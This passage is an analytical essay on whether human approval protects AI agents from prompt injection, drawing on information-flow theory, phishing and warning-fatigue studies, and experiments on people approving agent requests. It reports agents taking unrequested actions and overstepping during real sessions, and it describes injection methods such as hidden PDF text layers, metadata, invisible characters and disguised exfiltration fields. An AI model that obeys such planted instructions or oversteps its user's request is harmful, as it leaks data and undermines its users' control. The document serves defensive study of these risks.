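A program can also justify endorsing a value by checking it first. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, describe a service that must not release new data before an embargo ends. The service relies on a time supplied by the requester, who could enter a later one. If the policy allows requesters to specify any time in the past, the program can confirm that the time has passed and then endorse it. A human gate could work the same way, but only if the person's check would catch a malicious document.

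### Who influences the decision to trust

Researchers have also studied when a program may safely make exceptions to its security rules. Much of this work began with declassification, in which a program deliberately releases secret information. Under robust declassification, an attacker must not be able to affect whether the program releases information or what it releases. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) describes this as ensuring that an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches.

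Their example is a program that multiplies a secret number by an untrusted one and publishes the result. If the untrusted number is zero, observers learn nothing. An attacker who changes it to one learns the secret, so the program violates the rule.

The decision to endorse needs similar protection. A simplified version of an example from Myers and colleagues shows why:

```
if x then y := endorse(z)
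if y then v := declassify(w)
```

The attacker controls *x* and *z*, while *y* is trusted and starts as false. The secret is *w*, and anyone can read *v*. By setting *x* to true, the attacker makes the program endorse *z*, which can then trigger the release of the secret. The researchers' type system, which checks programs before they run, rejects this code because an untrusted value decides whether the endorsement happens. Askarov and Myers use a similar rule and call requiring a trusted context "crucial".

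If *x* were trusted, the type system would accept the program, although the attacker could still set *z* to true and release the secret. The programmer has declared with the endorsement that any value of *z* is acceptable. The type system requires the decision to endorse to be trusted, but it does not check whether the endorsement is wise.

The same distinction applies when someone pastes or uploads content. Suppose the worker had already planned to compare suppliers and uploads a price list downloaded from a familiar site. An attacker has altered the file but did not influence the worker's decision to use it. The decision satisfies the condition, but it would still be a mistake to treat the upload as an endorsement, because the worker has not established that the file would be safe whatever it contained.

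Suppose the supplier's email asks the worker to "upload the attached list to your assistant for a quick comparison". The attacker has influenced both the file and the decision to upload it, so the upload fails the test whatever the file contains. The Reprompt link also fails, because the attacker wrote the prompt and gave the victim the link that ran it. Roesner and colleagues anticipated this kind of manipulation in their own system, where a malicious app might tell users to "Push Ctrl-V to win the game!" so that they would grant it access to the clipboard. The kernel could confirm that a person had pressed the keys, but not that the person understood that doing so granted access.

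Most cases fall between these two. People decide which files to attach partly based on filenames, subject lines and senders' names, all of which an attacker may control. Under a strict reading of the rule, any such influence makes the decision untrusted, and very few uploads of outside content would pass. A more lenient reading would assume the person's judgment is trusted, whatever influenced it. But the formal results cannot justify that assumption, because they concern programs whose every input has a label, and nobody can label everything that influences a person's decision.

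This standard may seem unfair to people, who can notice that a request is suspicious and refuse it. That ability makes their judgment more like the time check in the embargo example than like an unprotected variable. But the embargo check works because it rejects every time value that breaks the policy. To provide the same guarantee, a user would have to reject all malicious content, and people catch only some of it, at rates that phishing experiments have measured.

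### What the attacker could not have read

Cecchetti and colleagues add another condition, called transparent endorsement. A program may endorse information only if the person who supplied it could have read it. The condition does not require that the person endorsing the information be able to see it, as the name might suggest.

Their example is a sealed-bid auction. Alice submits a secret bid, and Bob then submits one defined as hers plus one. Bob cannot read either number, but he wins by the smallest possible margin. The auctioneer should not endorse Bob's bid, because it contains information from Alice that Bob was not supposed to have. Nonmalleable information flow combines this condition with robust declassification.

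An agent could create a similar problem when drafting a reply to the supplier. Suppose the hidden instruction is to put a competitor's confidential price in a field labelled "reference number". The draft now contains a secret that the supplier could not read, in a form the supplier influenced. If the worker mistakes the price for an ordinary reference number and approves the draft, the supplier receives the secret. The condition would prevent the software from treating that approval as an endorsement, however carefully the worker had read the draft.

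These rules also make software easier to review. Programmers have long assumed that if a system tracks information flow, they can concentrate on the places where it makes exceptions. Kanniwadi and Myers proved a version of this for programs in a small language they designed, and a computer has verified the proof. In a program that passes their checks, an attacker with broad powers can achieve no more than one who can interact with the program only at those exceptions.

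The result does not cover language models, but it suggests that making endorsement explicit could make a product easier to review. If attaching a file left it untrusted, and only a separate, rare action could raise its trust label, reviewers would have only a few places to examine. They would have to examine almost everything the user did if every paste counted as an endorsement.

The human gate also has a more direct connection to integrity labels. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined when a program is free of confused deputy attacks and compared this property with information-flow integrity. They also proved that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different. So capabilities can improve on permissions that follow from a file's name, but designers still have to consider separately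 what the file's contents may influence.

### The visibility gap

Users often cannot find a malicious instruction even by reading carefully, because the model may receive parts of an item that never appear on the user's screen. Most of the examples so far do not account for this.

The difference can arise in several ways:

- **Hidden text:** A document can contain text in the same colour as its background, in tiny type or outside the visible area. A PDF can also have a text layer that differs from the printed page, as in Howard's algebra quiz.
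- **Metadata:** Files can carry titles, comments, image descriptions and other information that people rarely open.
- **Characters that do not display:** Some characters take up no space on the screen but remain in the text when someone copies and pastes it.

A user can inspect only what is displayed, but the model may receive more than that. If an attacker puts an instruction in the part that is not displayed, even a perfect reader will approve the item. More training or a clearer warning cannot fix this, since the user still cannot see the instruction.

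Ensuring that people see what they are approving takes a lot of work. In the access control gadgets that Roesner and colleagues designed, the kernel keeps other apps from covering or altering the button and gives the user time to notice it. But these protections apply to the button, not to the file the user picks with it. A system could display the picker perfectly and still pass on a document full of hidden text.

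Software can reduce the difference between what the user sees and what the model receives. It can show the user exactly what the model will receive, as Firefox did when it put the page's text into a readable prompt. Or it can give the model only what the user saw, for example by reading the text from an image of the page instead of extracting it from the file. Showing the full input works better for a short email than for a 60-page contract, which few people would read twice. Using an image removes metadata and characters that do not display, but very small or faint text might still reach the model if the software can read it more easily than a person can.

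Closing the gap would still leave instructions that are visible but look harmless. A line in the supplier's PDF might read, "Replies should include current contract terms for comparison." The worker could easily take this for normal business language, but an agent might follow it as an instruction.

### Fewer items or better inspection

A simple calculation can separate the gate's two possible benefits, which are letting in fewer items and catching some of the malicious ones. Let *n* be the number of items that could reach the agent, *m* the share that are malicious, *u* the chance that the user admits a malicious item, and *f* the chance that the model obeys it. If the items are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack is:

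1 − (1 − *m* × *u* × *f*)^*n*

The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. They assume that items are independent and that the model follows the instructions in 5% of the malicious items it receives (*f* = 0.05).

| Case | Items (*n*) | Malicious share (*m*) | Chance of admission (*u*) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software admits everything | 20,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 63% |
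| User chooses items and catches no attacks | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 4.9% |
| User chooses items and catches one attack in ten | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 4.4% |
| Same user, but attackers target chosen items | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 36% |

In this example, the gate reduces the risk from 63% to 4.4%, almost entirely by limiting how many items the agent reads. Reading fewer items would lower the risk to 4.9% even if the user inspected none of them. If the user instead inspected all 20,000 items and caught one attack in ten, the risk would still be 59%.

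Targeting can undo this benefit, because attackers who know that users must select each item have a reason to produce things people will select, such as invoices, job applications and answers to common programming questions. If this makes malicious items ten times as common among those the user chooses, the risk rises to 36%. At about 22 times as common, the risk returns to 63%, and the user's selection no longer lowers it. People who choose only files from colleagues they know might instead encounter fewer malicious items, and a tenfold decrease in their share would lower the risk to about 0.4%.

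The result also depends on the assumption that each attack succeeds or fails independently. Attackers often reuse the same text, and a model that resists it once may resist it every time. Suppose all the malicious items contain the same attack, which has a 5% chance of always working on the model and otherwise never works. The risk is then 5% if the software admits everything and about 3% with the gate. The gate's advantage shrinks because even a small number of items is likely to include the attack at least once. If attackers varied their wording, the result would be closer to the original calculation.

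Better inspection could compensate for targeting, but the user would have to catch 91% of malicious items instead of 10% to bring the risk in the last row of the table back down to 4.4%. Those malicious items include any whose instructions never appear on the screen.

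## Evidence on phishing, planted USB drives and repeated warnings

Much of the evidence on how well people catch malicious items comes from phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click a link, open a file or enter a password. Palmer (2026) reports in *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* that phishing was the leading way into organisations in the incidents that the security group Cisco Talos analysed. An employee who gets an unexpected email must decide whether to let something from outside go further, much as the worker does with the supplier's PDF.

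### Fifteen months of fake phishing

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Five of the emails linked to a fake website and three carried an attachment. Employees knew the company sometimes ran such exercises but did not know about the study. The company recorded clicks and what the researchers called dangerous actions, such as entering a password on the fake site or enabling macros (small programs inside Office files) in the attachment.

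Employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails and took a dangerous action on 4.1%. But over the 15 months, 32% of employees clicked at least once and 25% took at least one dangerous action. About seven in ten of those who clicked did so only once, so the company could not have solved the problem by singling out a few careless people.

Employees did not necessarily recognise the other 94% of the emails as attacks. The company did not record who opened them, and some people probably never read the message or had no interest in it. Employees' reports are firmer evidence. They used a button the company had added to its email program to report 11,035 of the fake emails, or about 9%, as suspicious. Others may have recognised an attack and deleted it without reporting it. The share recognised could therefore be anywhere from roughly 9% to 94%, and the user in the earlier calculation who caught one attack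 in ten would be near the bottom of that range.

The experiment also tested warnings. A third of the employees saw a short notice above each fake email saying that it looked suspicious, a third saw a longer notice that listed the reasons, and a third saw no notice. Employees without a warning clicked on about 10% of the emails, compared with 3.6% for the short warning and 3.3% for the detailed one. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant.

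These figures probably overstate how well the warnings work, because the company put warnings only on the fake phishing emails. A real filter also flags some legitimate mail, which gives people a reason to doubt its warnings. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that some employees may have learned to associate the warning with attacks or with training exercises.

### Employees as a shared detector

One person who reports an attack can protect colleagues who would have missed it. About 10% of the reports on the fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a real campaign targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, the company would receive 8 to 25 reports, probably including one in the first five minutes.

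Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the experiment. Their reports were accurate 68% of the time, or 79% if spam counts as a correct report. Software sorted the reports first, so the IT department had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day by hand. In the last five months, employees' reports helped identify 252 real phishing campaigns that had sent the company 28,830 emails.

A company could use the same approach for files that attack AI agents, but it would work best against attackers who send the same file to many people. Suppose each recipient has a 9% chance of reporting an attack, independently of the others. An attack on 100 people would almost certainly produce at least one report, but an attack on three people in the accounts department would produce one about a quarter of the time. Recipients would also need to notice something wrong, which they may be unable to do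 if the instruction is hidden.

### What training adds

Companies often respond to phishing by training their staff. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, half of the workforce was assigned to training. Employees in that half who fell for a fake email saw a page explaining what they had missed, with an instructional video and optional quizzes. That half went on to click more often than the other half, 3,593 times against 3,087. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. False reassurance could explain the result, but only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the survey completed it.

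*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a larger test of training, covering 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, over eight months in 2023. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten, and failed by clicking its link. The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other groups saw one of four training pages, either static or interactive and either general or tailored to the email.

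On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The content of the email mattered far more. A message about their Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while one about a change to the vacation policy got 30.8%. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had failed at least once, up from 9.7% after the first month. Hundreds of people avoided seven fake emails and then clicked on the eighth.

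The training had little chance to work because few people engaged with it. Only employees who clicked saw it, more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later than those who had started one without finishing. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation because employees who finished the static training showed no such benefit. But the interactive version required people to answer every question and fewer of them finished it, so those who did may have been more careful than those who finished the static version.

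The hospital also required annual general security training, and employees who had just completed it failed about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. Ho and colleagues describe a smaller follow-up by Lain's team in which training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for future failures. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

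Both experiments used fake emails written for a broad audience, and attackers who research their targets may fool more people. AI also makes persuasive emails easier to write. SC Media, summarising Microsoft's Digital Defense Report 2025, gives click rates of 54% for phishing emails written with AI and 12% for conventional ones. That comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the emails and recipients were, since the hospital's click rates varied seventeenfold between messages sent to the same workforce.

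### USB drives in a car park

*Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, by Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues, reports an experiment with planted USB drives, which, unlike phishing emails, came with no request. In April 2015, the researchers left 297 drives around the University of Illinois, in places such as car parks, hallways and classrooms. Some drives had no label, and others had keys attached, a return address, or a label reading "Confidential" or "Final Exam Solutions". The files were web pages that loaded an image from the researchers' server, so the researchers could tell when someone opened one. The pages also explained the study and offered a paid survey.

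People took 290 of the drives (98%) and opened files on 135 (45%). The share they plugged in lies between those figures, because some people may have taken a drive without using it or plugged one in without opening a file. Someone opened a file on the first drive within six minutes, and half of those 135 drives were in use within about seven hours.

The tempting labels made no statistically significant difference to how often people opened files. They did so on 50% of the drives marked as confidential or as exam solutions and 45% of the unlabelled ones. The rate was lower for drives with a return address (29%), perhaps because finders could return those without looking inside. This difference was not statistically significant either.

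Of the finders who answered the survey, 68% said they plugged in the drive to find its owner, and 18% said they were curious. But nearly half of those who could open either the owner's résumé or holiday photos opened a photo first. When asked about precautions, 68% of respondents said they took none. Ten scanned the drive with antivirus software, and five either sacrificed a personal computer or used university equipment to protect their own.

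The study covered only one campus, and the people who chose to answer the survey may have been those with the most respectable motives. Still, its setting is closer to that of someone attaching a file for an agent than the phishing experiments are. The finders had a goal of their own, and opening the drive seemed a natural way to achieve it. A person in that position may never consider whether the object is safe, because they haven't received a message that might seem suspicious.

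### When warnings work

Security specialists used to assume, largely from laboratory studies, that people ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt checked this assumption in *Alice in Warningland* with data from ordinary browsing. They analysed 25.4 million full-page warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed between late April and early July 2013 to users who had agreed to share usage data. Users could click through all of these warnings to reach the site.

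| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded the malware and phishing warnings most of the time. Both browsers showed them only for sites on a list that Google maintained, and the list was almost always right. SSL warnings were much less reliable. They could mean that someone was intercepting the connection, or just that the site's owner had set up its security certificate badly or let it expire. A user who had seen many harmless SSL warnings had some reason to dismiss the next one.

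The gap between the browsers' SSL figures has several possible causes. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome asked every time, so repeat visits to a few favourite sites could produce many of Chrome's clicks. Chrome did not let users click through on certain important sites, which Akhawe and Felt estimate could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. The Firefox figure came from a small sample of people using a test version. Design probably played a part too. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

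Two common ideas for improving prompts, requiring more clicks and offering more information, did little in these data. Chrome required two clicks to pass a malware or phishing warning and Firefox required one, yet Chrome's users passed more often. In Firefox's three-click SSL warning, 84% of the people who made the second click also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as necessary. Users opened Chrome's explanation for only 1.6% of SSL warnings.

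Expertise did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users and people running early test versions of the browsers, who are probably more technically skilled than average, clicked through several of the warnings more often than others. The browsers did not record which sites people were visiting, so the data cannot show whether these users judged the risk correctly or were overconfident.

### Seeing the same warning again

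Akhawe and Felt also found signs of habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt or warning that someone sees repeatedly. Chrome users clicked through the most common type of SSL error more often and more quickly than rarer types. But the pattern could have another cause, since different errors may occur on different kinds of sites. Experiments can better isolate the effect of repetition.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning and kept falling after that. The drop was smaller for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time.

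Most of the same team then studied habituation over a longer period. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Each day, the participants viewed 260 images, including 40 different warnings shown four times each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied, for example by turning red, adding a symbol or jiggling. Over the five days, the participants' eyes rested on fewer points and activity in some brain regions declined. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the loss. Attention declined more slowly for the warnings that varied.

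People do not normally see 160 warnings a day while lying in a scanner, and less attention does not necessarily mean worse decisions. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which students used their own Android phones. Each weekday for three weeks, the students downloaded and ranked three apps from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and every student had passed a quiz on these rules.

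The analysis covered 102 students, who saw about five permission warnings a day. At the start, they rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. By the end of the three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings changed appearance rejected 76%.

The test was easy in that the danger appeared in plain words on the screen, the students knew what to look for, and they could always choose another app. When the warning never changed, they still installed almost half of the risky apps by the end. But the students were installing apps for course credit and a small payment, so they may have cared less than they would when choosing apps for themselves. Three weeks is also too short to show whether people eventually ignore warnings that keep changing.

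Vance and colleagues also describe an earlier online experiment in which people saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession before its content changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. This is worrying for a product that asks permission each time an agent reads something, because a dangerous request may look almost exactly like the harmless ones before it.

### ClickFix

In the phishing and warning studies, people had a chance to stop before they acted. The ClickFix technique relies on persuading people to take several deliberate steps to run the attacker's command on their own computers. Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix* describes a web page that shows a fake error message, browser update or CAPTCHA (a test that the visitor is human), then tells the visitor to copy a command and paste it into a part of the operating system that runs commands. The text is obfuscated, so most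 people could not tell what it does even if they read it. Email filters and other defences against malicious downloads often fail to stop the attack because the user runs the command.

ClickFix accounted for 47% of the cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team examined how attackers first got in during 2025, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). The security company ReliaQuest found that it had become the leading way to deliver malware, Palmer (2026) reports in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique*. Netskope Threat Labs also ranks it first worldwide, although its prevalence fell by 31% from the previous period.

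ClickFix has a smaller share in some other records. In Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), 19% of ransomware cases in the third quarter began with malware, mostly through ClickFix, while 28% began with attackers exploiting an exposed service. Each company counts different incidents among different customers, so the percentages are not directly comparable. They also do not show how many people saw a ClickFix page and left, and the technique could be profitable even if only a tiny fraction of visitors complied.

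For the user as gatekeeper, the kind of act involved matters more than how often it happens. Victims deliberately open the right window, paste the text and run it, yet they do not want what the command does.

An attacker could use the same trick against an AI agent. A web page might claim that visitors must paste a block of text into their assistant for a document to display properly. Many people who would hesitate to run an unfamiliar command might see no harm in pasting text into a chat, even though the assistant may treat it as their own words.

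### From clicking links to attaching files

None of these studies measured how often people give malicious files to an AI system. In the earlier calculation, the risk from targeted attacks was 36% for a user who admitted 90% of malicious items. If the user admitted them at the hospital's click rates for phishing emails, the risk would fall to about 14% for the most effective email and about 1% for the least effective.

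The real admission rate is probably higher than the phishing studies suggest, partly because phishing emails often contain visible clues. The sender's address may not match the name, or a link may lead somewhere unexpected. The detailed warnings in the experiment by Lain and colleagues pointed out such mismatches. A real supplier's price list that an attacker has tampered with may contain no such clues, in which case practice in spotting phishing would not help.

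Visible clues help when the whole file is fake. If a stranger impersonates the supplier, the worker might notice an odd address and never attach the PDF. Phishing experiments, including the large differences they found between convincing and unconvincing messages, are a reasonable guide to such cases but a much poorer one to genuine documents that someone has tampered with.

People's reasons for acting also differ. Many of the hospital employees who did not click may have had no interest in the email. The worker needs the price list for a comparison of suppliers due that afternoon, so a lack of interest will not stop them from attaching it. The vacation email, which probably mattered to almost everyone, may therefore be a better comparison than the average one. The people who found the USB drives were also pursuing a goal. However, files that people seek out may come from safer sources than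 unsolicited email does.

Unlike a warning, attaching a file doesn't interrupt the user's work, so there is no prompt to tune out, even after hundreds of attachments. It also means that nothing makes the user pause to consider the risk. A designer could add a confirmation to every attachment, but it would appear mostly for harmless files, much like the SSL warnings that Chrome users usually clicked through. It would also look the same each time, and the students' rejection rate fell from 87% to 55% under that condition.

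The browser data suggest a more promising design, in which software looks for a specific danger and warns only when it finds it. For example, the software could compare the text it extracts from a PDF with an image of the page, and alert the worker if the file contains sentences that do not appear on the page. The warning could show the worker those hidden sentences.

False alarms would still be a problem, because many legitimate PDFs contain text that nobody sees. Scanned documents often have an invisible text layer to make them searchable, and errors in that layer would show up as differences from the visible page. Software accurate enough to avoid these false alarms could often remove the hidden text without asking anyone. A warning would be most useful in uncertain cases, where the worker may have information about the document that the software lacks.

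## Experiments on people approving AI agents' requests

Most people see browser security warnings only occasionally, but someone working with a programming agent can face dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

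### What an approval rate leaves out

A careful user would also approve most requests, because most are harmless. Suppose one request in 200 is dangerous and users approve 97.5% of the harmless ones. Their overall approval rate will be 97.0% if they reject every dangerous request and 97.5% if they approve every one. The overall rate is therefore a very poor measure of how many dangerous requests users catch.

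Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' response to plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans. People clearly read some of what an agent shows them, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they think it is unsafe.

The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, prompts did not make clear what a command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code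 in the script run. The analysis covers only cases that went wrong, so it does not show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about approving AI agents' requests and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may be tired of the prompts. Software that learned from those approvals could approve requests its user would refuse when less tired.

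### Testers and a classifier see the same commands

To find out how many dangerous requests people catch, researchers have to plant some. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked in a coding environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

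Testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The drop looks like habituation, but Anthropic does not explain how it chose when each tester saw the command, so people who saw it late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early.

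The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, so adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic supplies the classifier and published these results while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most plans. The test may also have favoured the classifier, because the testers had no code or data of their own at risk and clearly dangerous commands are probably the easiest kind to detect. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped during employees' real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people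 review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the gap could partly reflect differences in the work they were doing.

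These figures mostly concern the agent's mistakes rather than attacks on it. Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off and no other safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the models' own resistance accounted for nearly all of the protection. The test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how well a person would have done against the same attacks.

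### Noticing that an agent has been misled

In the study closest to the supplier example, people used agents that an attacker had already compromised. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate for a post. Each person completed three of the nine scenarios. In one scenario, an invisible text layer in a candidate's PDF résumé inflated the candidate's qualifications. In another, hidden instructions in a patient's questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high depression score. Other attacks used a web page, code comments, an email and the description of a ride-booking tool.

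After each task, participants answered whether they had noticed anything unusual in the agent's output. The researchers compared three levels of warning:

- With a **disclaimer** at the start of the session, 8.6% noticed something.
- With a **reminder** beside every response, 20.0% did.
- With an **alert** that interrupted them when the output was suspicious, 25.0% did.

Fewer people could correctly describe the attack: only 2.7% of those shown the disclaimer and 17.2% of those shown the alert. The method section and the tables give different sizes for the three groups, so it is hard to judge how precise these comparisons are.

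The alert helped most when people could easily check the output. It raised the share who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 9.3% to 15% for email. Some participants who missed the attack took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. Technical expertise did not help. Among participants who saw only the disclaimer, IT professionals noticed problems slightly less often than others (6.8% against 9.6%).

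Participants were judging the agent's answers, not deciding whether it should read the résumé. Still, the results give less reason to expect that users who let in a bad file will catch the mistake later by noticing the agent behaving oddly. Someone who trusts a ranking of candidates has little reason to check it against every résumé, and an agent that secretly favours one candidate may not look odd.

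### Watching an agent work

People may do better if they can watch the agent and step in. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* with 16 manipulative web designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and terms buried in long text. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on eight others by watching recordings of it. They could pause a recording, or skip it to show that they disagreed.

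For ten of the designs, participants avoided the manipulation more often with the agent than alone. Four designs fooled nobody in either condition, and two worked slightly more often on people with an agent. The share of participants who avoided boxes ticked in advance rose from 33% alone to 80% with the agent. But only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, and they often escaped by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, without having spotted the trick.

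Operator itself also accounts for some of the avoidance. In an earlier test without people, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask its user about the other five. Participants overseeing Operator did worst on those same five, with avoidance rates from 25% to 82%.

Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention to what it had chosen. One participant said, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases with the agent, compared with 59% without it. A worker following an agent through a supplier's website might look only at the prices it copies.

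### Rules that people write in advance

Users could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared this approach with two others. The analysis included 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

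| Design | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model handles some actions and refers the rest to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User writes rules in advance | 10.9 | About 40% |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection. Each person set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Under this design, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and users had approved 133 of them when the assistant asked. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, but protection was also weakest in the original randomised sample. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between this design and approving every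 action remained statistically reliable.

In the design with automatic review, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so every failure to block one was the user's decision. These users had eight fewer harmless prompts to answer but showed no sign of being more careful as a result. A single short session may not be long enough for fatigue to matter.

Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. This was not necessarily a mistake, since many would welcome the call even though they had not requested it. The rules people chose for private data are harder to defend. A "never" rule would have blocked every unrequested look at private data without stopping anything the tasks required, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Participants felt in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor measure of how well a system protects them.

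### More informative prompts

Better choices in the prompt can change what people grant. Many tools that agents reach through MCP offer only "Allow Once" and "Always Allow", so someone who chooses "Always Allow" for a search of one folder may also be letting the agent search the whole computer. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, which offers narrower permissions, such as searches within a single project. They tested it on 16 people, of whom 13 had said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts and only three said they read prompts carefully.

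Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, which limited those permissions, and in 13.3% with the ordinary prompts, which did not. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. The study recorded their choices and opinions but did not measure whether they caught attacks. A narrow permission can still limit the damage from a careless approval, because the agent has to ask again before going beyond it.

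Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured whether people catch bad requests. In their main example, which is close to the supplier case, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions injected into a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and filename are fine, so an ordinary permission prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

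The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each one 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Four groups saw different prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
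| The same facts, with the data's origin and the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of connecting those facts for them is less certain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two most detailed prompts.

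Someone who answered 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes with the most informative prompt and 27 minutes with the short one. Few people would put up with 55 minutes of approvals a day, so a detailed prompt is practical only if software handles most requests without asking.

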